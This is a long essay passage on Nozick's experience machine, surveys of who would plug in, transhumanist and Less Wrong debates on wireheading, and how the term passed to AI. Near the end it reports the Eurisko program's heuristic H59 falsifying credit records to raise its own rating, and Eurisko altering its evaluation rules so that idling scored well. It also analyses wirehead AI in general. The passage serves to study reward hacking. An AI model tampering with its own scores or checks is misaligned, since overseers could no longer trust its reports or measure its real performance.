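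### Nozick's machine, step by step

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that can give them any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain and thinks he is writing a great novel or making a friend, unaware that he is in the tank. He chooses two years of experiences from a large library, and when they end he comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth.

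The argument runs as follows:

1. The machine would give you the best experiences you could have, and they would feel real.
2. If nothing mattered to you except how your life feels from the inside, you would have no reason to stay out.
3. You would stay out.
4. So something matters to you besides how your life feels from the inside.

The second step depends on Nozick's stipulations. If the machine might break down, a person who cared only about experience could sensibly refuse it. Nozick therefore tells readers to ignore who would service the machines, and adds that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. The third step is a prediction about readers. Nozick expected them to agree but offered no survey as evidence.

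Nozick gives three reasons for staying out of the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither courageous nor kind nor witty. Finally, the machine confines its users to a world no deeper than people can construct, and many want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thought this explained why disputes about psychoactive drugs are so bitter, since some people regard the drugs as small experience machines and others as a way to a deeper reality. Huxley's soma fits the first view and his moksha the second.

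Nozick then imagines two more machines to make up for what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He still finds something missing, because these machines live our lives for us.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the example so that the choice is for the rest of one's life, without breaks every two years, and the machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. He also says he has no objection to plugging in for a while, and that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses. So his argument doesn't clearly count against Smart's worker, who spends a few hours at the switch each evening.

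### Caring about more than pleasure, and being better off without the machine

People often use the example to support two different claims. The first, about motivation, is that people care about more than their own experiences. The second, about well-being, is that pleasure is not the only thing that is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* similarly distinguishes psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain motivate us, from ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value.

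Refusing the machine is fairly direct evidence against the view that only pleasure motivates us. A defender of that view can reply that people who refuse are still unconsciously pursuing pleasure, perhaps because the thought of the tank is unpleasant now. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who reviews the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine*, accepts that this may explain part of the reluctance, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

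People's refusal to use the machine doesn't by itself establish a conclusion about well-being. Buscicchi points out that most people value wealth, but this doesn't show that those who don't are mistaken. He thinks a better version of the argument infers that contact with reality is valuable because this best explains why so many people value it. That inference fails if something else explains their answers better.

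People may also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own good. When Guido Löhr asked philosophers about it, one answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." That philosopher cared about something besides pleasant experience, but might still have believed that the machine offered a better life to the person inside it. The later argument about AI depends mostly on the claim about motivation, because it concerns what an agent would choose, not whether the choice would be good for it.

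### How the wire differs

Nozick's machine supplies a whole simulated life, with friends and achievements that the user believes are real. The wire supplies only pleasure, and a man with a droud knows that he is sitting in an armchair with a cord running to the wall.

People can therefore consistently accept either the machine or the wire and refuse the other. Someone who hates being deceived could refuse the machine but use the wire, because the wire doesn't give them false beliefs. Someone who cares only about experience, but wants it to include adventure and love, could enter the machine but refuse the wire, which offers only pleasure. Refusing the wire is thus weaker evidence that people value reality than refusing the machine is, though it may be better evidence that they want more than pleasure.

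In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) criticised the whole debate because Nozick's machine offers more than pleasure. It offers a rich life in which the user might pursue truth or beauty, so people who accept it need not be hedonists. Inglis instead asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

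This question is the closest any of these surveys comes to wireheading, but it isn't about a personal choice. Someone might want a droud and still be appalled by a universe in which everyone does nothing but use one. Buscicchi adds that some respondents may have imagined the machine as boring, contrary to the description.

### How many people refuse

On 15 August 2012 Dan Weijers handed out survey sheets in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each sheet described one of seven experience machines. He reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students given Nozick's 1974 version, about 84 per cent, preferred reality.

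Professional philosophers answer much the same way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll, 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, 13 per cent said they would, and the rest gave some other answer. The organisers had asked only whether respondents would enter. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, they later wondered whether they should have asked what is rational, a question that a philosopher with a husband and son might answer differently.

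Weijers found much less resistance in a later survey, which he presented as *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He recruited 140 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked them to imagine that it was 2062 and that they had already tried a machine, which they remembered as vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness and disability. He told them to ignore the effects on their families and assume that the machines always worked, then asked what it would be best for them to do, considering only themselves. Forty-two per cent said they should accept a permanent place in the machine.

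He calls this a clean version of Nozick's original, but the respondents were not students taking part in class, the description stresses the enjoyment, and the question is about what is best for oneself. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

Weijers also found that people were more likely to plug in if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. Each step up the depression scale went with about 42 per cent lower odds of refusing. He had tested many traits and had not yet corrected for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would fit Robinson's suicidal Karen Scholz.

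### Would you unplug?

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed Nozick's question by asking whether people would want to be unplugged from an experience machine if they learned they were already in one. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain was plugged into the machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program.

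De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 students. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to stay. Of those told only that life outside was not at all like the one they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

People usually quote this study as finding that only 13 per cent chose reality. That figure comes only from the version in which real life was a prison cell, a detail Buscicchi omits when he cites it. We learn little from people preferring a pleasant illusion to prison, and Nozick had explicitly set aside comparisons with terrible lives. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the participants chose to stay in the machine even though a millionaire's life awaited them outside. If people valued contact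 with reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left.

De Brigard attributed these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this account, people choose to stay where they think they already are, whether that is reality or the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as another possible cause. Weijers had also argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people turn down Nozick's machine.

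The small samples are a weakness, and De Brigard never gave Nozick's own scenario to comparable students. Reversing the story also makes the machine the familiar option, so the bias toward the familiar remains but now favors the machine.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a story about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Of 77 students, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

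The Boris story raised support for the machine by about 40 percentage points over Nozick's original. In a 2018 presentation, Weijers attributed 16 of those points to removing other distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to Boris's divided past, the part aimed most directly at status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken that bias, so on these figures status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 points. That effect is substantial, but 45 per cent of the students still recommended reality to Boris, who had enjoyed it far less than the machine.

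### Keeping one's friends

The philosopher Basil Smith gave the best reply to the charge of bias, arguing that people who refuse to unplug may be holding on to particular people and places, which is not irrational. In a 2011 study, he asked a more varied group than De Brigard's students about starting a new life outside the machine, and 71 per cent preferred to stay in. Weijers (2019) took up this reply in *There's No Place Like Home*, asking whether attachment to people, rather than to the status quo, might explain his own earlier results.

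In a second version of his online survey, Weijers told 101 respondents that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent, and he concluded that people care less about reality than about other people.

This result weakens the idea that people value reality as such, but it also suggests that many of them care about something beyond experience, as Nozick argued. In both versions, the machine provides convincing and even improved copies of the user's friends. If respondents cared only about the experience of friendship, it should have made little difference whether their real friends were still outside. The 26-point rise suggests that it made a large difference, and that many people had refused the machine because they were attached to their actual friends.

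Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the Boris case mixes two questions, because a person can think that reality is good for Boris and also that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 of whom chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

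Buscicchi criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives are equally good. Rowland had partly addressed this by asking for explanations, and only one of the 73 people said that it made no difference. Buscicchi's other objection is harder to answer. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose it in case reality matters too. Rowland's result shows that almost everyone gives reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

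### Distrust of the machine

Some people refuse because they worry that the machine will break down or that its pleasures will disappoint, although Nozick stipulated otherwise. According to Buscicchi, Weijers found signs of this in the written reasons of 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine. Löhr looked more broadly for failures to imagine the scenario as described, and found them in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople, so training in philosophy did not make them less common.

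If all the distrustful students in Weijers's class had accepted the machine, about 56 per cent of the class would still have refused. Nine per cent of refusers also objected that coming out every two years would be depressing, a complaint that a hedonist could share and that Nozick's 1989 version removes. If they had accepted too, just under half the class would have refused, provided nobody gave both reasons. These estimates of refusals are low, since some of those students would surely have found another reason to stay out.

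The written reasons also may not show why people chose as they did. Weijers acknowledges that people may make up a justification for a choice when they can't see its real cause. Classifying the reasons also takes judgement. Weijers counted students who called the machine unnatural as having overactive imaginations, but Nozick himself objected to living in a man-made world.

### Failure to imagine the pleasure

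People may also understand the offer but be unable to imagine how good the machine would feel. They can easily picture losing their family, but reading the words "a lifetime of bliss" doesn't make them feel any. If so, they refuse because their imagination is limited, and they might choose differently after trying the machine.

Smart's cable car example is part of a reply. He knew how he would feel on the way up and still wanted the ticket, so correctly predicting a feeling doesn't settle what a person wants. Portenoy's patient knew the current well and sometimes wanted to be kept from it. But Weijers's online respondents, who only had to imagine remembering the machine as vastly more enjoyable, accepted it far more often than his students accepted Nozick's. The samples differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the imagined memory.

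None of these surveys measured how vividly people imagined the pleasure, so this explanation has less evidence than status quo bias or distrust. But it is hard to rule out for the wire, because few people have felt anything like the steady bliss that Niven describes.

### How far the answer depends on the question

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the means of delivery alone may matter a great deal. Buscicchi reports that 29 per cent of people in their study accepted a brief version of Nozick's machine, while 53 per cent accepted a pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so those who take it keep their real friends and know what is going on around them. Buscicchi concludes that the pill instead tests whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances. That makes it more useful for this history, because the pill is more like the wire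 in this respect than the tank is.

| What people considered | Survey | Share favouring the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, 1974 wording | Weijers, students | 16% |
| The experience machine, in one line | PhilPapers, philosophers | 13% |
| A brief version of the machine | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| A pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| A machine they remember enjoying | Weijers, online | 42% |
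| The same, with family and friends in machines | Weijers, online | 68% |
| Staying in the machine, with Monaco outside | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | Weijers, students | 55% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | Rowland, online | 10% |
| Pure pleasure for every sentient being | Inglis | 5% |

When researchers offer people Nozick's machine as a change from their current lives, 58 to 84 per cent refuse, depending on the sample. Gil Hamilton's confidence about Owen would have been reasonable even if Owen had been a stranger, and Gil knew him well. But the minority who accept is too large to dismiss as confused, and most people no longer refuse once the friends have gone or when the choice is about Boris.

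The range of acceptance is even wider for the wire itself. Half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents would take a pill that lets them carry on with their lives, while almost nobody in Inglis's survey wanted a world of permanent highs. Niven's customer is somewhere between these two cases. He keeps his senses and the world stays as it was, but he may never want to leave his chair again.

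## The wirehead in transhumanist debate, 1995 to 2013

Transhumanists hope to use technology to redesign human bodies and minds. Unlike the students in Weijers's classes, who knew that nobody was going to offer them an experience machine, transhumanists thought they might one day face something like that choice. Many of them treated wireheading as a practical danger, because a person who can change what gives him pleasure may put himself in a state he never wants to leave.

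### Pearce on the wire and the rut

David Pearce, a British philosopher, was more sympathetic to wireheading than most. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his 1995 online manifesto, he called for using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. People's moods would still rise and fall with events, but they would always feel some degree of well-being.

Pearce was also active in the movement's organisations. In *Dave's Diary* (1998) he records that on 2 January he tried to register a web address for the World Transhumanist Association, but a speculator had already registered it and wanted $3,000 for it.

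Pearce discusses the wire in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an undated essay on his website, HedWeb. It quotes a remark the Dalai Lama made in November 2005, so the present version is later than the first mailing-list debates. Pearce complains that when people hear of lifelong happiness, they picture either Huxley's soma or a rat at a lever, and recoil. He wants to separate the goal of lifelong happiness from both pictures, but he also thinks we can learn something about boredom from the rat.

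People tire of food, drink and sex, but according to Pearce they would never tire of direct stimulation of the brain's reward pathways, because pleasure itself "exhibits no tolerance". He argues that boredom is also a state of the brain, so the right current would make it impossible, even if outsiders imagine such a life as monotonous. He attributes their disgust to evolution, which attached strong feelings to ideas as well as to things like food and injury. He also objects that experimenters withhold self-stimulation from severely depressed people on ethical grounds, when they could be refining it as a treatment.

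Pearce's claim about tolerance is too strong. Olds's rat with a septal electrode eventually had enough, and so did a few of Delgado's patients. When animals keep pressing for a whole day, this shows that they still want the current, but it is weaker evidence that they still enjoy it. Pearce describes this distinction between wanting and enjoying in the same essay but doesn't apply it to his own claim.

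Pearce nevertheless rejects uniform bliss as a goal. He calls the wirehead's condition a rut, and regards drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" until genetics can do better. Moods carry information, and they can continue to do so at a higher level. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is the best anyone can feel, a woman whose mood moves between 70 and 100 can still notice that a friendship is going badly and do something about it. If her mood is fixed at 100, nothing that happens to her friends can make her feel worse. Pearce rejects wireheading because it keeps pleasure constant, without agreeing with Nozick that pleasure is not enough.

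### Digital junkies on the Extropians list

Much of the early discussion took place among the Extropians, a transhumanist group around the philosopher Max More. Their mailing list began as a private one for paying members, and nobody archived the early messages. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. According to *Hedonistic Imperative (was Re: plant humans)*, a message sent in December 1996, the list had moved to a more open platform that August, and members had since mentioned Pearce's manifesto several times without discussing it in any depth.

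The earliest known message about wireheading in uploaded minds (minds copied from brains to computers) dates from that same August, so members may well have discussed it before. On 23 August Eugene Leitl wrote that an uploaded person would have access to all of his own reward circuitry. "It is extremely straightforward to become a digital junkie", he warned, reminding readers of the rats.

Anders Sandberg, then a student in Stockholm, answered the next day in *Re: sex* (Sandberg, 1996). He thought that regular backups would protect an uploaded mind against accidental damage, but he was less sure whether other people should help someone who had entered a bizarre state of motivation, such as a person who enjoys chanting prime numbers and finds this perfectly logical. A backup would not help this person unless someone else restored it, because he would see no reason to do so himself.

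Sandberg also wrote the earliest known message on the list to connect Niven with electrical addiction in people. In *Re: Hedonism*, on 6 October 1996, he wrote that the rat experiments had led to "nightmarish visions of electrical addiction (Niven's 'tasp')". He named the wrong device, since Niven's addicts use a droud and the tasp needs no electrode. Neither message contains the word "wirehead".

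Sandberg brought up Niven to disagree with him. He doubted that the brain has any real pleasure centres, because patients with implants had reported pleasant feelings but "no electronic orgasms". That isn't quite right, since Delgado's survey included three points that did produce orgasms. But Sandberg's main suggestion, that the electrodes had reached systems of motivation, was close to what Berridge's experiments were showing. Less Wrong took up the same point fourteen years later.

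Other members wanted to tie the reward system to achievement. Ira Brodsky had argued that nobody can conquer death while remaining a slave to physical desires. When told that hedonists are not slaves, Brodsky (1996) answered that it is too easy to convince yourself you seek pleasure voluntarily. Sandberg proposed linking the pleasure centre to some measure of one's own progress. Brodsky then suggested that transhumanists might program themselves to have an intense orgasm whenever they gained important knowledge or created something of value. Ungman (1996), in *Pleasure re-programming*, called this an excellent idea. He was already trying to train himself to associate lust with success and wealth.

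These were proposals to rewrite a person's reward function, and they are open to reward hacking. Someone who has an orgasm with every important insight has a strong motive to judge his insights important. If a device judges them instead, he has a motive to learn how to fool it.

By January 1999, More was treating the choice of moods as a design question for the transhumanist movement and suggesting it as a possible conference session (*Happiness*, More 1999). He told Yudkowsky, whose experience seemed to be the opposite, that he was most productive and intelligent when happy. By happy he meant actively engaged in creating things, which differs from the passive pleasure of Niven's wireheads.

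### Pills for the joy of discovery

A conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock became one of the standard examples in this debate. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls a talk in which Stock predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than real research. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

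Yudkowsky would refuse the pill even though he grants that it would feel better. Happiness usually follows when people get what they want, but he argues that this doesn't show they value only happiness. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he feels better, but that need not be his only reason for taking it. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts.

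For full value, he wants a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He doesn't value discoveries that nobody enjoys, and a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures no one will ever see is worth nothing to him. Like the food-bank volunteer who has no use for false records, he would also refuse to live in a simulated world among people who aren't real, even if he could take another pill to forget that he had moved there.

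One critic compared Yudkowsky to a dying patient who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural. On this view, he has mistaken a means to happiness for an end, and calls it an end simply because he can. The comparison works only if he really wants happiness. The patient presumably wants to live, and antibiotics would let her, but the pill would not give Yudkowsky the discoveries he says he wants.

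### Wanting the wire and enjoying it

Yudkowsky's essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and later moved to Less Wrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that opened in 2009. The debate there turned to brain research. Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, asked whether wireheads enjoyed the experience at all. He explained the difference between wanting and liking partly with a passage he credited to Wireheading.com, and the same passage appears in Pearce's essay.

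Alexander gave two examples from his own life. He usually had no desire for Pringles, but after eating one he badly wanted a second, though they tasted no better than before. He also loved every second of writing a novel, but could not motivate himself to sit down and write, and never got past the second chapter. He warned that someone who pays a surgeon for the wire might end up wanting it the way he wanted Pringles, desperate to keep the current running but no happier for it.

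This also matters for anyone who infers people's values from their choices. Alexander recalled an economist's comment on a poll in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. Since they were free to leave, the economist concluded that they were lying. Alexander replied that a person may enjoy his family more than his phone and still be more motivated to work overtime for the phone. By the same reasoning, the fact that a wirehead never unplugs doesn't show that the wire is good for him, or even pleasant.

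But enjoyment isn't obviously a better guide than choice, even if choice is a poor one. Alexander saw that a helper who gave people only what they liked might produce another form of wireheading, with the electrode in a different place. One reader had studied the research on happiness, which recommends long walks, meditation and fewer stressful ambitions. The reader didn't look forward to such a life and preferred getting what one wants to being made happy.

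In June 2011 another contributor to the site combined the brain research with a harsher version of Nozick's machine. This machine gives its user more pleasure than any orgasm for an abnormally long life, and its builders fire both user and machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light, where nobody can ever interfere. Most people decline the offer, and to show that they aren't simply misreading their own desires, the contributor cited an experiment in which rats short of salt for the first time went after very salty food. The rats had never found such food pleasant, so they cannot have been pursuing a remembered pleasure.

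The rat experiments are good evidence that animals want things for reasons other than past enjoyment, but weaker evidence about wireheading. Readers pointed out that a smoker can hate smoking and still crave it, and few people would conclude that cigarettes have a value beyond pleasure. A better-designed machine could also stimulate wanting along with liking, leaving its user with no unsatisfied wants.

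### Can a refusal be mistaken?

In a January 2010 exchange, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that a friendly AI, a hypothetical machine that acts on people's real interests, might tell them that they would choose the wire if they understood how good it was. He thought people who had never tried it shouldn't be so sure they didn't want it. Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, answered a cruder argument, that we would be glad of the change once we were wireheaded. Sotala later added a correction.

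Kaj Sotala's reply to the cruder argument is strong. Since wanting and liking are separate, a surgeon could wire someone to crave the current, to not care whether it continued, or even to enjoy every minute and want it to stop. What the patient says afterwards depends on which operation he had. Sotala then imagines "anti-wireheading", an operation that leaves a person in terrible pain but makes him seek to stay in it. He would resist any attempt to restore him, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that he had been wrong to refuse the operation beforehand.

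This led Sotala to the broader conclusion in his title. He argued that if a person doesn't want something, tries it and then wants it, the experience has changed them, and they weren't mistaken earlier about what they wanted. He allowed that people can be wrong about what they will like.

A reader objected that the reluctant wirehead's story has the same outline as that of someone who doesn't want to try sushi, is talked into it and then eats it all the time. That person will naturally say he had been mistaken. Another reader explained the difference by what each man had expected. The first wrongly thought that sushi would be disgusting, while the man who refuses the wire is right to expect bliss. A clearer example is a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop. He may still have been right not to want it.

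Wei Dai used the example of choosing between two flavours of ice cream. You know nothing about their taste, so you choose the red one because you like red. An AI then tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how both tasted, and you would presumably switch. Sotala agreed that he would, because he had wanted the better taste all along. But a person who wants the best ice cream that isn't blue has no reason to switch, and a person who wants the best life without a wire likewise has no reason to accept one.

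Wei Dai also sorted the ways in which a want can change, drawing on an earlier list by another member:

| What changes the want | Wei Dai's verdict |
|---|---|
| Working out a logical question | Acceptable |
| Learning from new evidence | Acceptable |
| Correcting a past error in reasoning | Acceptable |
| Forgetting something | It depends |
| Making a new error in reasoning | Unacceptable |
| Unintended physical change, such as brain damage | Unacceptable |
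| Deliberate physical change | It depends |
| Anything else | It depends |

He regarded learning what the wire feels like as new evidence, and being turned into an anti-wirehead as more like brain damage. But the current would inform a person about the feeling and at the same time alter the brain that has to judge it.

Wei Dai could avoid this by having the AI give a person the knowledge of how wireheading feels without applying the current. Sotala doubted that this would change anyone's mind, because remembering bliss is different from feeling it. Without some emotional pull, the memory would add nothing to what the person had already accepted, that wireheading feels a thousand times better than anything else. Wei Dai answered that a person can know wireheading is "best" without knowing how good it is. Sotala conceded that knowing exactly how good it is might sway some people, though not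 many.

Another argument for wireheading was that most people would welcome a slight improvement in mood, then perhaps another, until they were just short of full wireheading and could see that the last step was worth taking. But each step may change what the person cares about, so their agreement at the end carries little more weight than the anti-wirehead's. Other readers raised a similar worry about asking what people would want if they were wiser, since the answer may depend on the order in which they learn things.

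In *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?*, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2013) tells readers who say they don't want endless pleasure that they are lying to themselves, because pleasure is by definition the experience of satisfying wants. Berridge's rats, which liked sugar without wanting it, are a direct counterexample. Cannon does allow that one part of a person can want the wire while another part wants something else. He advises people to decide now, because anyone who waits for first-hand experience will almost certainly remain a wirehead until it destroys him. If he is right, trying the wire is a very poor way to find out whether refusing it was a mistake.

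Sotala's title is too strong. Someone who turns down the wire because he expects to get bored could be wrong about that. But someone who expects the bliss and refuses anyway, as Yudkowsky did with the pills, can't be corrected by learning that the bliss is real. Weijers's online survey gives a rough idea of how common this is, since 58 per cent of respondents turned down a machine even when told to imagine that they remembered enjoying it. Because they only imagined the memory, Wei Dai's doubt about how well anyone can picture such pleasure remains.

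A fairer test would be to let people try the current, wait until any craving had passed, and then ask them. Portenoy's patient was still using her stimulator when she asked to be kept from it, so her case doesn't meet that condition.

### One definition for people and machines

By 2012, members of Less Wrong were using "wireheading" for electrodes, heroin, Nozick's machine and programs that rewrite their own goals. A post that November was an attempt to find what these had in common. It distinguished an agent's true utility, calculated from the real world, from a substitute utility that the agent calculates from its model of the world. In its definition, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such discrepancies.

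A man who wants to be fit might judge his progress by a step counter. If he straps the counter to his dog and is pleased with the total, he is exploiting a discrepancy. The definition covers this case well, and because it doesn't mention pleasure, it can also apply to a machine that feels nothing.

Heroin addiction was one of the post's examples. Its definition of wireheading covers an addict who cares about his children and feels that all is well while he neglects them, but not someone who wants to feel good, takes heroin and feels good, because he has got what he wanted. A reader complained that by this definition a person could have a wire put into his brain for pleasure and not count as a wirehead. Defenders replied that nearly everyone who did so would also have other values, which the wire would make them neglect. That is probably true, but applying the definition still requires first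 deciding what the person truly values, which was the subject of the refusal dispute.

A meditator who sits for hours in a state of joy is harder to classify. If she values calm and knows that nothing outside the room has changed, she has no false picture of the world and is not wireheaded. But if she began meditating to make an unpaid debt feel settled, and it now does, she is wireheaded. Someone watching her or scanning her brain might see no difference between the two cases.

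Another reader pointed out that if true utility means the spread of one's genes, diet soda and contraception make nearly everyone a wirehead. The post's author replied that this follows only for people who consider genetic fitness their true utility function. Pearce questioned the post's idea that a wirehead produces "counterfeit" utility. He noted that chronic nerve pain is just as bad even though it signals nothing useful, and asked why bliss should be less good because it signals nothing.

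Suppose a cleaning program keeps a count of the rooms it has cleaned and finds that it can edit the count. If its true utility is the number of clean rooms, it wireheads itself by changing the count to a million. But a program that simply chooses whatever makes the count highest has no utility other than the count. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments. He argued that in a human wirehead, a part that values pleasure wins out over parts that care about the world, whereas the program has no such division and does exactly what its code specifies. In his view, it is wireheaded only by the standard of what its programmers intended.

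## How the word passed to machines, and the argument that they would refuse

Nearly thirty years before members of Less Wrong discussed programs that edit their own counts, a real program raised its own score in much the same way. Its author reported this in 1983 as a strange bug. In 2001 Yudkowsky classed it as a form of wireheading and argued that a more intelligent machine would see what was wrong with the trick and refuse to use it.

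### The rule that signed other rules' discoveries

The program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had conceived in 1976 to make discoveries in fields including number theory, circuit design and the building of fleets for a war game. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that it worked by applying heuristics, rules of thumb such as generalizing any operation that has often succeeded. Every concept in the program had a record, with an entry called Worth that rated the concept's value as a number. The operation of joining two sets, for example, had a Worth of 650. Heuristics had the same kind of record, so Eurisko could write new ones, rate them and delete the bad ones.

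One of Lenat's examples shows the process working properly. Eurisko tried to generalize a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" to an "or" in the test for when it might be relevant. The new version's test marked it as relevant much more often, but it never truly was. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that change in such tests. It tracked how they performed, and two became permanent, one in altered form.

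A heuristic called H59 got its high rating differently:

1. Eurisko made a new conjecture and gave it a high Worth.
2. H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.
3. H59 then appeared to be partly responsible for the discovery, which raised its own Worth.
4. Because H59 did this with every good conjecture, its Worth quickly reached 999, close to the maximum.

The rating excited Lenat's group, but they had to watch H59 closely to find out what explained it. If the other heuristics made forty good conjectures in a night, and the best of them was responsible for six, H59 would put its name on all forty without contributing to any. This is reward tampering, because H59 falsified the records on which its rating depended.

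Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he wrote. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat on another incident. While running overnight, Eurisko changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, which met the new standard perfectly. In this case Eurisko changed the standard itself, whereas H59 had only falsified the records.

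H59 was a rule with no model of what Worth was for, and it did not decide to cheat. Because Eurisko favoured rules with high ratings, a rule that inflated its own rating was likely to last once it arose. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, aptly called it a "parasite" in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Eurisko is good evidence that a system with access to its own score can end up inflating it, but weak evidence about how a machine that understands what the score is for would behave.

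### Niven's word in a glossary

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how an AI could stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. He circulated a draft among transhumanists in April and released the finished version in June. Its glossary traces "wirehead" to Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" and Robinson's *Mindkiller*. Yudkowsky writes that Niven's story called the habit "wireheading", but a reader who later browsed the story for the word found only "current addiction".

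The glossary then defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. A "wirehead problem" is any failure in which an internal indicator becomes the AI's actual goal, or in which part of a mind cheats by assigning itself value, as H59 did. The "wirehead fallacy" is the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above everything else.

Of the three terms, only the fallacy involves pleasure. For the other two, Yudkowsky kept only the part of Niven's idea in which a sign of success replaces success itself.

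### Why Yudkowsky expected a machine to refuse

Yudkowsky was answering people who told him that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure, since nothing else would be rational. He replied that pleasure and pain evolved to give animals feedback, and that a machine able to reason can manage without them. An AI that slips on a banana peel while crossing a room can work out, without feeling pain, that it should have looked at the floor, and in future give more weight to whichever part of its program had suggested looking.

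Some of these critics made a subtler claim, that an AI will come to care more about whichever piece of code registers success than about its goal. Yudkowsky answered that if indicators always replaced what they indicate, the process would never stop. An AI that preferred a counter of its achievements to the achievements themselves might fill whole solar systems with memory to store a larger number. But by the same reasoning, it would go on to prefer its belief about the counter, and would merely think that it was storing the number.

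This is a good reply to the claim that every indicator must displace its goal. It doesn't help with a program coded to maximize one particular counter, because such a program has no reason to move on from the counter to its beliefs about the counter.

His main answer is that an AI would judge the prospect beforehand, by its present goals. When it imagines a future in which its goal system has broken down and it has huge amounts of pleasure, it considers how well its present goals would do there and disregards how satisfied the later AI would be. It therefore thinks "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!" Sotala's later defence of people who refuse the wire relies on the same reasoning.

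Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions, including changes to its own code.
2. It ranks those results by the goals it has now.
3. Its goals are about the world, and the indicator is only evidence of how well it is achieving them.
4. It correctly predicts that seizing the indicator would do nothing for those goals and would probably stop it from pursuing them.
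5. So it leaves the indicator alone.

Eurisko is not a counterexample to the argument, because H59 made no predictions. The argument depends most on the premise that the machine's goal is about the world. Without that premise, a machine can wirehead no matter how well it predicts the consequences, as Omohundro's example of a chess machine shows.

### Two chess machines

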